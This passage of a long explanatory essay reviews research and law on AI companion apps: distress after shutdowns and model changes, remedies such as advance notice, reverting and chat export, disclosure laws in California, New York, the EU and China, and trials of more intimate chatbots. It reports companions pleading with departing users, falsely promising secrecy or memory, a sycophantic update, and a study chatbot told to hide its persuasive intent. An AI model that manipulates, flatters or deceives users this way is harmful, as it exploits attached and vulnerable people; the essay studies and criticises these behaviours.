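| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate closes |
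| Less interaction, or less of it kept | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat |
| Narrower range of interaction | 5 | ChatGPT passes sensitive messages to another model |
| Change of model | 4 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 makes characters repetitive |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app stops working |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika drops erotic role-play |

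Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the changes, commercial or organisational circumstances for 11, and product development for five. (One change had two reasons.) Many of the companies therefore had a defensible motive, and some had little choice.

The researchers also gave each event a high or low score on four risk factors. The first is relational discontinuity, which means that users lost a way of keeping up the relationship or had it severely restricted. Removing GPT-4o scored high on this, while the sycophantic update of April 2025 scored low because the model and its features were still available. The other three factors are whether the change directly affected an especially vulnerable group such as children, whether the company failed to explain the change adequately beforehand, and whether it failed to provide any transition support. A chat export, a refund or continued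 access to the old model counts as transition support, but an explanation or apology doesn't.

The type of event doesn't determine these scores. All five narrower-range changes scored high on relational discontinuity, although users could still open the app and talk. The two cases where users lost one way to reach the companion scored low because another way still worked.

Nineteen of the events drew enough discussion on Reddit to measure a reaction. The researchers gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. They used programs that other researchers had trained on forums about depression, anxiety, stress, suicide and loneliness to estimate how much of each day's discussion resembled those forums. They also used a word list to measure the emotional tone of grief-related language.

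The statistical model first predicts what each forum would have looked like without the disruption. It does this from the forum's own trend and from three unaffected forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. It then estimates how far the real posts departed from that prediction. In simplified form,

log-odds on day *t* = predicted level + θ + ψ*t*

where *t* counts the days since the disruption, θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in slope afterwards. The jump may differ with the four risk factors:

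θ = θ₀ + γ₁*s*₁ + γ₂*s*₂ + γ₃*s*₃ + γ₄*s*₄

Each *s* records whether an event scored high or low on one factor, and each γ is the extra jump associated with a high score.

For suicidal language, the γ for relational discontinuity is 0.376. Raising *e* to that power gives 1.46, so the odds are 46% higher after an event that scores high on this factor than after an otherwise similar one that scores low. Odds aren't percentages of posts, and the difference matters. Suppose that after a low-scoring change 2% of posts contain suicidal language. This baseline is invented. The odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204, and multiplying by 1.46 gives 0.0297. To turn that back into a share of posts, divide it by one plus itself:

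0.0297 ÷ 1.0297 = 2.9%

The high-scoring change would therefore mean 29 such posts per thousand instead of 20. The model's 95% interval for this γ is 0.097 to 0.647, which corresponds to 22 to 37 posts per thousand.

Relational discontinuity was also associated with 35% higher odds of loneliness, and a lack of transition support with 49% higher odds. On average, disruptions raised the odds of anxious language by 10% and of suicidal language by 11.5%, regardless of their scores.

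The evidence for some of these results is weak. The interval for the average rise in suicidal language runs from −0.012 to 0.226, so it includes no change. Do and colleagues kept such results because they used a different standard, which limits how often the reported effects are expected to point in the wrong direction. Only seven of the 22 effects they report have intervals that exclude zero, including the links from relational discontinuity to suicidal language and loneliness, and from missing transition support to loneliness.

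The collection includes only events that cut off users' access completely or caused a documented negative reaction. It therefore leaves out updates that nobody minded, so the average disruption in the model is probably worse than the average update.

Reddit language is an imperfect measure of distress as well. People who write that a company "killed" their companion use some of the same words as people in a suicide forum, and a program that looks for familiar word sequences may confuse the two. Grief language had a more positive tone after events with high relational discontinuity, though that interval also crosses zero. This may reflect a similar measurement problem, since users saying goodbye may have written about how much they loved their companion. The study measures what whole forums wrote in a fortnight, so we can't infer from it how many individuals became ill.

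### Advance notice

Of the four factors, poor communication had almost no visible effect. It made no reliable difference to the immediate jump in any kind of distress. After poorly explained changes, the odds of depressive language grew by an extra 1.4% a day, but the interval for this estimate also includes zero.

However, in an experiment titled *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Gahui Kim and colleagues (2026) ended people's immersive interactions with an AI either suddenly or after a warning. According to Do and colleagues' summary, the warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more strongly attached.

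Both results can be right. Kim and colleagues measured how individuals felt when an interaction ended, which is different from what users post on a forum after a company changes its product. Do and colleagues also counted communication as either adequate or not, and Soulmate counted as adequate because it gave its users about a week's notice before it closed. A week may be long enough to say goodbye but not to find other support or move a companion elsewhere.

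Companies may also take more care to announce the changes that hurt most, which would make notice look less useful than it is. Five of the ten well-explained events were withdrawals of a service, character or model, compared with six of the 20 poorly explained ones. The statistical model allows only one starting date per event, so it can't separate distress on the day of an announcement from distress on the day of the change.

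ChatGPT is weak evidence that advance notice helps, even though OpenAI advertised GPT-5 beforehand and ChatGPT users reacted more mildly than Replika users did. The two products attract different users, and advertising a better model isn't the same as telling people they are about to lose the old one.

Kim and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on whether notice helps, because it tested that directly. Giving notice also costs companies little, and it lets users save their chats or cancel a subscription before it renews. Companies should give notice whenever they can, but they shouldn't expect it to prevent grief, since Soulmate's users had a week's notice and still described the closure as a death.

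### Going back to the old version

Inspired by Replika's reversal in March 2023, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the option to undo an update reduces the harm. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in anything deep. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. The table gives the average mourning scores out of 100.

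| | No way back | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to revert reduced mourning for a cold companion by about a quarter. It seems odd that it didn't help more, since users could apparently undo the whole change. De Freitas and colleagues had expected the option to soften the grief that follows a sense of loss, but later analysis suggested that it makes people less likely to feel that the original has gone in the first place. People who could revert still rated the cold companion 70 out of 100 for having become someone else. Perhaps users find it hard to forget that their companion rejected them, or that the company could change it again.

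When an update changed nothing, the option to revert made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because they wondered why the company would offer it. Companies should therefore offer reversion for updates that users will notice, not for every bug fix.

These updates were imagined, and the Reddit data can't show whether users recovered when their companions came back. The working paper's posts stop at the end of February 2023, and the published study's 30 days end in early March, both before Replika restored anything.

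Legacy access, where the company keeps the old model available for a time, is a more limited version of the same remedy. Subscribers got about six more months with GPT-4o after it returned. But running an old model costs money, and the company may have had good reason to remove the features users miss. A regulator won't accept a button that brings back what it has just prohibited, and a company that withdraws a model because it flatters vulnerable people can't responsibly keep it running for the users most attached to it. These objections are weaker for ordinary upgrades. If users could switch between the old and new versions for a few months, they could adjust at their own pace, and the company would see how many prefer to go back.

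### Taking the companion elsewhere

When Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, turned towards business customers, it gave users a tool to export their conversations. Users value such records. When Chai limited visible history to 14 days, people objected that they used old conversations to look back and to pick up where they had left off.

An export works well as a keepsake but less well as a way to move a companion to another platform. Mara's export would carry over the history and perhaps her description, but the new platform would use a different model, and the model strongly influenced how she sounded. Ru discusses an earlier experiment by Ruth Aylett and colleagues in which an agent moved between bodies. Its memory of earlier interactions alone wasn't enough to convince people that it was the same agent. A Soulmate user who pastes old chats into another app may likewise feel that the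 companion there isn't the same one.

The export should include at least the chats, the persona description and the stored memories, in a format other apps can read. It should belong to the user alone, because any company that used the file to recreate Mara would also receive her user's private conversations.

Embodied went further and released OpenMoxie, which was meant to let the community keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. It is the only one of these remedies that can outlast the company. It suits families with some technical skill. Moxie's families still faced the burdens that Cagiltay and colleagues describe, even though Do and colleagues scored the closure well on both notice and transition support.

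We also can't tell from that score which kind of support works. Do and colleagues counted an event as supported if the company offered any qualifying measure, so the loneliness result covers exports, refunds and legacy access together. The benefit seems to be short-lived. Lonely language was much more common at first after unsupported events than after supported ones, but the difference shrank by about 3.8% a day. At that rate it would disappear in ten or eleven days, although the study only covered 14. Some lonely users may have recovered by then, and others may have left the forum.

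### A planned ending

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) argues that companies should design the end of a companion as deliberately as the rest of it, and reports that no platform has done so. Its proposals draw on how people recover from a loss. In its last weeks, a companion would help the user work towards personal goals and practise dealing with other people. It would also mark role-play clearly as fiction, and the user would leave with social skills that last after the app is gone.

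Some of this would suit Mara's user. If she knows the date, she can ask the questions she always meant to ask, and Mara can suggest that she ring her sister. But the proposal assumes that the companion replaced human company the user could find elsewhere. A user whose disability keeps her mostly at home might feel that she is being told, yet again, to get out more.

The farewell also needs care, because some companion apps already plead with users who say an ordinary goodbye, and a model that plays a dying partner could do much worse. Mara could say plainly that the service closes on Friday and that the user didn't cause it. She shouldn't beg or claim to be afraid, and the company shouldn't use her last conversations to sell another product. Cagiltay and colleagues also recommend emotional closure for families, clear communication, and preserving what can be preserved, but nobody has yet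 compared a planned ending with an ordinary shutdown.

Money is a further obstacle. Embodied closed because its funding collapsed, and Character.AI would have had to wind down during bankruptcy if nobody had bid. A company in that position has few staff left to write an export tool and little money to run its servers for a last month, so it would have to build the tool and set the money aside while business is still good.

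## Telling users what a companion is and can do

A company could tell users on the first day that their companion may change or disappear, rather than waiting for a shutdown. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to tell users instead that the companion isn't human, although hardly anyone in the studies of companion users believed it was.

### Four messages and the expectations they address

Telling users "This is an AI" corrects the belief that a person is writing the replies. That is useful to a young child, or to someone who comes across a chatbot on a social network and takes it for another user. Mara's user, who downloaded an app to talk to a fictional ship's cook, already knows that no person is writing the replies.

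The message "It does not feel" addresses the expectation that the companion cares about the user and will suffer if she leaves. People can accept the first message but not this one, as the woman whose Replika asked for a holiday seems to have done.

Telling users "It may forget or change" corrects their predictions about a companion's memory, character and permanence. A user who knows that Mara is a language model may still not know that it can use only the last three days of conversation. Paterson (2025), in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, concludes from the distress over Replika's updates that at least some users didn't realise the company could change its product at will.

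The message "Take a break" is about how the user spends her evening and doesn't correct a belief about the companion. At most, it counters the impression that she has to stay because Mara wants her to. It will do little good if Mara then answers her goodbye with "You're leaving already?"

### Experiments on labels and disclaimers

The best recent test of an AI label comes from a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

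About a third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label, with a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one about concealment. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
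|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no practical difference. A statistical test ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and people felt about as warmly towards the labelled chatbot as towards the unlabelled one. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

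The instructions gave people information they didn't have. Compared with people who saw no label, those who read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale. They didn't become significantly angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds.

These participants had no attachment to the chatbot and talked to it for six rounds at most, so the experiment can't show how a notice would affect someone who has had a companion for two years. It does suggest that a notice works only if it contains something the user doesn't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may wear off with repetition.

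*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on information that people might use in important decisions, found signs of this. Average trust in AI content was 3.84, above the midpoint of the scale, even with a warning that the content could be wrong or incomplete. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One thought it showed that the AI was aware of its limits, and so trusted the information more. People who were used to AI products seemed to treat the warning at the top as background text.

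A companion that admits to a poor memory could therefore gain trust it hasn't earned. Mara's user might reason that because she is so frank about forgetting, she is probably right about what she does recall.

### Repeated reminders and isolated users

Supporters can argue for regular reminders even if users already know they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, accepts that users know this but thinks they begin to react to the AI as they would to a human. On this view, a reminder is useful because it interrupts a growing attachment.

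Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued against this in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it is a mistake to expect much from reminders when people have knowingly sought out a chatbot. A reminder could worsen the distress of someone who is already isolated. Suppose it is two in the morning, and Mara's user has just described her father's funeral when a notice appears that she isn't communicating with a human. She already knew that, and now she is thinking about how no human is awake to talk to her.

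The two researchers think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation. A reminder is probably less harmful when the user is asking about recipes than when she is lonely, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows how strong such a bond can become, but not whether reminders would have helped or harmed.

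Neither side has direct evidence, because no one seems to have published an experiment that tests repeated reminders on people with an established companion. The persuasion experiment counts slightly against Bores, since a label that stayed on screen throughout the chat didn't make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot. But a message that interrupts the conversation might have a different effect. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves want research on how to phrase reminders and how reminders affect dependence (MSUToday, 2026).

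A trial could randomly assign users to reminders on a timer, reminders that wait until an emotional conversation is over, or no reminders. It would need to run for weeks and measure loneliness as well as hours of use, because a reminder that drives lonely people away from the app would look like a success if researchers counted only hours. It would also need to stop early if isolated users got worse.

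*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a more specific prompt that encourages users to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. "Have you told your sister about the funeral?" gives Mara's user something to do, unlike "take a break". Such a prompt could still hurt someone who has nobody to tell, so a company shouldn't send it to everyone on a timer either.

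### What the laws require

California's first companion law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking a companion is human, the company must give notice that it isn't. For users it knows are minors, the company must always disclose that the companion is an AI. It must also remind them at least every three hours of continued use to take a break and that the companion isn't human. An earlier version, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required a notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours, whether or not a reasonable person would be misled.

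Users injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the state's definition of a companion to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how the company markets it.

California has already changed its rules for minors through Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the old rules without the same delay, so from January to June California apparently won't require either the three-hour reminder or its replacement.

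From July, companies that allow children to use their companions must periodically remind the children that they are talking to an AI. By default, they must also switch off memory between conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. The default time limits for children must be an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

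New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It protects adults as well as children. The enacted text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. A separate bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have added that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law doesn't include this.

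Neither state defines a continuing interaction. Someone who talks to Mara in ten-minute visits may never reach three hours, but in New York that user could see the same opening notice 365 times a year. New York's three-hour rule also has no exception for users in distress, the situation that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious from the context. According to Tech Policy Press, companies may be able to use this kind of exception in several places, though not in California when the user is a minor. A company that markets its app as an AI companion could argue that its adult users need no notice.

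| Message | California, SB 243 | California, children from July 2027 | New York | EU, Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Yes, repeated periodically | Yes, for all users | Yes, unless obvious |
| It does not feel | No | No notice, but companies must take steps to stop the companion claiming emotion | No | No |
| It may forget or change | No | No | No | No |
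| Take a break | Known minors, every three hours | Usage reminders | No | No |

None of these laws specifically requires a company to tell users what a companion will forget or when it will change. Adam's Law, which comes closest to addressing this, switches memory off for many children but doesn't explicitly require companies to tell them that the companion will therefore forget. It also requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a substantially modified companion, but not to warn the children who already use the old one.

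China's measures on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, target the relationship between users and the AI. Sixth Tone reports that they ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", and that companies' responses included immediate deletion at Alibaba's Qwen and a three-month grace period at ByteDance's Doubao.

More rules are likely. American state legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

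### A notice about what the companion can do

Designers worked on more specific notices before modern companions existed. In 2019 Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues studied an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. They found that people accepted the assistant more readily when they were prepared for its mistakes, for instance by being shown its accuracy. But a user can easily check whether an email contains a meeting request, and the assistant's errors weren't personal.

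In a two-day workshop, 13 people aged 18 to 24 also wanted a chatbot to make clear from the outset which kinds of mental health support it could and couldn't give (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*). The participants rarely discussed what might happen to the personal details they wanted to share with it, so a company can't rely on users to ask about everything they need to know.

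For Mara, a specific notice might read:

> Mara is software. She can use about the last three days of your messages and the facts on your Memory page, which you can edit. She may forget or misremember anything else. On 1 March we will move her to a new model, and she may sound different. You can keep the current version until 1 June and download your chats at any time.

The generic alternative is the label "Mara is an AI, not a human." Suppose a user's father dies and she tells Mara on Monday. From the generic label, she can't tell whether Mara will remember this on Friday. With the specific notice, she knows she can add it to the Memory page that evening. She also has a deadline for saving her chats and three months to get used to the new model.

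The notice helps mainly by letting the user prevent Mara's mistakes. It may not make the mistakes hurt less when they do happen, since Burgoon's experiment suggests that an expected failure can do as much damage as an unexpected one.

Khadpe and colleagues' holiday experiment suggests that companies should worry less about admitting that a companion has a poor memory than about making it seem cold. Fewer people might try the companion if the company admits this. But first impressions weaken with use, as Morabito and colleagues found with descriptions of models, so the company would lose little by being accurate with people who stay.

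Telling users accurately what a companion will remember is difficult. "Three days" is right only for someone who writes a certain amount, and a talkative user might fill the window in one day. The software can also fail to retrieve a fact listed on the Memory page. The app could calculate the figure for each user and update it, and promise reliable access only to pinned facts that are in every input. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures about a persuasive chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise mislead users. A promise to keep an old model running until June should also be binding and open to audit.

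The timing of the notice also matters. Few people will remember a paragraph from the sign-up page six months later. When a user mentions her father's death, the app could ask, "Save this to Mara's memory?" She then learns of the limit when it matters and can save the fact with one tap. The app should ask only about important facts, or she will start to dismiss the question without reading it.

A company could test the notice by asking users to predict which of ten recent facts Mara will recall, then comparing their predictions with what she recalls. If people who saw the notice predict no better than people who saw only "Mara is an AI", the notice has failed, even if they all remember seeing it.

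### Removing misleading cues

A warning is a weak remedy if the companion contradicts it. A user might see "Mara is software and can't feel" at the top of the screen and, below it, a message from Mara: "I cried when you told me." Paterson suggests that people may disregard such disclaimers and trust their emotional intuitions. A company could instead stop the companion from claiming to have feelings.

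*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of Reddit posts about Replika that identified four features that can mislead users. A chatbot may seem to know and remember them, sound surer than it should, and seem concerned about them. Users may also assume that the company is monitoring conversations when it isn't. The posts came from people who chose to write about their mental health, so we can't tell from them how common these impressions are. A label reading "not human" wouldn't correct the assumption about monitoring, because that assumption is about the company.

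Promises of secrecy are the clearest case for removal. If Mara says "This stays between us", she makes a factual claim about who can read the conversation, and it is usually false. The chats that Character.AI put up for auction came with users' IP addresses and other metadata, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A character's promise of secrecy could not have kept an adult's chats out of the sale.

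Promises to remember are almost as easy to fix. Ordinary software can check each reply for phrases such as "I'll never forget that". If the memory program hasn't saved anything, the app can replace the promise with an offer to save what the user said.

Claims to feel or understand are harder to judge. Paterson discusses the philosopher John Danaher's argument that a robot that acts as if it has feelings deceives nobody in any important way, because we can't directly access other people's feelings either and can only respond to what they show. Paterson answers that this argument works only if users understand that the AI is simulating feelings. People may hide their feelings, but they do have them, and most of us don't know how an AI produces its displays of emotion.

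The fiction complicates this further. "I'll leave soup on the stove" is also false, but it doesn't mislead the user, because she knows there is no stove. She may take "I've missed you" as part of the same story, or she may believe it. The difference is probably whether she would act on it, for example by cancelling dinner with a friend so that Mara won't be lonely.

Some evidence suggests that a companion could still be useful if companies stopped it from claiming to have feelings. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) covers more than 2,000 interactions with 115 participants. It distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is showing an understanding of what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is appearing to share the feeling. Affective empathy affected how humanlike and close the model seemed, but had no significant effect on trust or usefulness.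 Warmth and cognitive empathy affected all four.

Mara could therefore drop "I'm heartbroken too" and keep "You were dreading that phone call, and then it came." She would probably seem a little less close, and a user who wanted a partner might resent that. If the company also removed her warmth, it would lose much more.

Changing how the company describes the product may matter less than changing how the companion talks, though the evidence is mixed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared descriptions of AI systems with and without humanlike wording and found no meaningful difference in how people's perceptions changed. But most of the results for language models were inconclusive, so they don't rule one out. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found the effect its title describes,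 so calling a product a companion may change perceptions more than describing it with a few humanlike verbs.

The effects of a model's own behaviour can take time to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user, and measured attachment by whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end. More relationship-seeking models affected this choice after repeated use, but not after a single session. Short experiments on cues may therefore underestimate what a company would achieve by removing them.

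Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, would go further and treat conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human relationships. They trace emotional reliance to designed warmth and simulated empathy, and to training that rewards both. Their approach would remove most misleading cues at once, but it would also remove what many people want from a companion.

Adam's Law takes a middle course for children. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also take such measures to stop it from claiming a special understanding of the child, simulating romantic interest, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. A child could still talk to Mara, the fictional cook, about the sea, but the company would have to take reasonable measures to stop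 Mara from saying she gets sad when nobody writes.

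## Which expectations a companion should meet

Adam's Law limits how close a companion may become to a child in California. For adults, the law leaves most of that decision to companies. Some people want companions to meet users' expectations of continuity and intimacy more fully. Others want to discourage users from expecting care that a machine can't give. A third group wants companions to offer warmth while supporting the user's other relationships.

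### One message and three replies

Suppose Mara's user writes on a Friday night, "I've told my sister I'm not coming on Sunday. I'd rather stay in with you. You're the only one who gets me."

| Position | Mara's reply |
|---|---|
| Meet the expectation | "Then Sunday's ours, love. I'll get the soup on. I've looked forward to it all week." |
| Lower the expectation | "I'm a computer program, so I can't understand you as a person would. If you change your mind about Sunday, I can help you write to your sister." |
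| Offer warmth and support other relationships | "Soup's on whenever you want it. But you came back from hers in March laughing about the burnt potatoes. What's put you off this time?" |

The first reply gives the user what she asked for but also rewards her for cancelling. The second is accurate, but the user, who has just said that only Mara understands her, may feel she has now lost Mara too. The third keeps Mara's voice and asks a real question. It depends on the memory software having stored the detail about the burnt potatoes, because without it Mara could only make a generic suggestion about seeing family.

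The third reply also depends on the sister being good company. If the user answers that her sister spent the last visit insulting her, Mara should drop the subject of Sunday and ask who else the user likes to see. A companion that promoted family visits by rule would encourage her to see her sister again despite the insults.

### The case for meeting expectations

Companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit because they felt heard.

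Another study in the review found that daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had first met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Most lonely people also don't have the option of texting an assigned peer.

Supporters can add that adults are entitled to choose their companions, and that much of the harm comes from companions changing or disappearing. This is a good argument for continuity but a weaker one for intimacy. A company can keep Mara's memory and manner stable without having her say she has looked forward to Sunday all week. Stability protects people who are already attached, but more intimacy will probably attach more people, and more strongly, to something the company may later withdraw.

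### The case for lowering them

Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) object to companion apps promising care at all. They argue that people care for one another because each of them can be hurt and need help. Replika has no needs or experiences, so it can't return a user's concern, yet the app encourages her to confide in it and worry about it. She gives real care and gets a simulation, which Monti and colleagues think injures her dignity even if she enjoys it. They also fear that people who get used to such relationships will expect less of friendship in general.

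Three critical academics each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. They knew how language models work, but one began to feel sorry for the confused, apologetic chatbot and bought it some jeans. The same person stayed online for half an hour after being called to dinner, despite not enjoying the conversation. Three people's journals can't show how common this is, but they do show that people who understand the technology can still be drawn in by it.

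The argument seems strongest against a product that calls itself "the AI companion who cares". If Mara never claims to care, and her user enjoys her like a character in a novel, it's harder to say who has injured the user's dignity. Monti and colleagues could answer that a humanlike design draws out people's concern whatever the company promises, and the jeans are some evidence for that. They would rather see AI help people talk to each other, or connect them with human therapists.

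Mustafa Suleyman, then running Microsoft AI, had a different worry in his 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He expected that within a few years companies would be able to build AI that seems conscious, and feared that people would then campaign for the rights of machines that feel nothing. So he wanted AI to be useful without claiming feelings or desires. His argument is about society, so it would apply even if every user were happy with their companion.

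### Trials of more and less intimate AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the best test of these positions, a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the activations of an open Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had life experiences. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

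The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was in the first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth session | +4 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
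| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

People became more attached to the relationship-seeking AI, but it made no measurable difference to their health. This counts against both the hope behind the first position, that intimacy is good for people, and any prediction that it quickly harms them. There is some support for Suleyman's worry: after a month of talking to the relationship-seeking versions, people believed slightly more strongly (by 4.9 points) that AI is conscious, though a single conversation had no such effect.

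Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, and found that 23% of participants fit this pattern. They estimate that giving people a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one increases the share who fit it by about four percentage points (one extra person in every 23). When the conversations were also personal, the increase was about nine points (one in 11). These are trends over four weeks, not diagnoses of addiction. The growing sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

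Attachment peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most effusive one put people off. A warm but restrained companion may therefore be the kind people get most attached to, which is awkward for people who favour a compromise. The versions differed in humour, claimed emotion and signs of interest all at once, so the trial can't show whether a company could keep the warmth without the attachment.

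The other awkward result is that better memory didn't make participants like the AI more or improve their health. Half of them had an AI that could use their earlier chats, and they rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. However, these people hadn't chosen a companion, and a month of short chats contains little for an AI to forget. Memory in a companion is worth fixing because users are hurt when it fails, and this trial didn't measure that hurt.

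### The OpenAI and MIT studies

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change may have come from something else, such as the holidays.

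People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This is a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but some people may have talked more because their month went badly.

The two voices seemed to do better than text once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the voices made people talk for longer (about six minutes a day for the engaging voice, versus just over four for text). Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a false difference or hide a real one.

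With the same adjustment, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but less dependent on ChatGPT. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had personal conversations for a month also ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Both effects are tiny, and neither trial let people pick their own companion. Still, the results don't support the idea that confiding in an AI every day improves people's lives.

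*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a related study from the same partnership, examined how people use ChatGPT when nobody assigns them a topic. It used automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users of the voice feature were slightly more distressed than others by changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. An average across all users can therefore hide what happens to the people who treat ChatGPT as a companion.

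*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) comes closer to testing companionship because it compared people who talked to Replika for three weeks with a control group that played word games. It found no significant overall effect on people's social health. But three weeks is short, and people assigned to use Replika may differ from those who seek it out.

### What happens when people stop

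In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

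The effect is small. On the four-point loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used, 0.10 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly during the ban. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and only 442 answered the later survey.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and errands, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally ask an AI. If even asking an AI practical questions can displace human contact, a companion could displace more of it. But the trial doesn't show this, and it probably excluded the people for whom this matters most. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who considers herself married to her Replika would presumably refuse.

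### Surveys of people who already have companions

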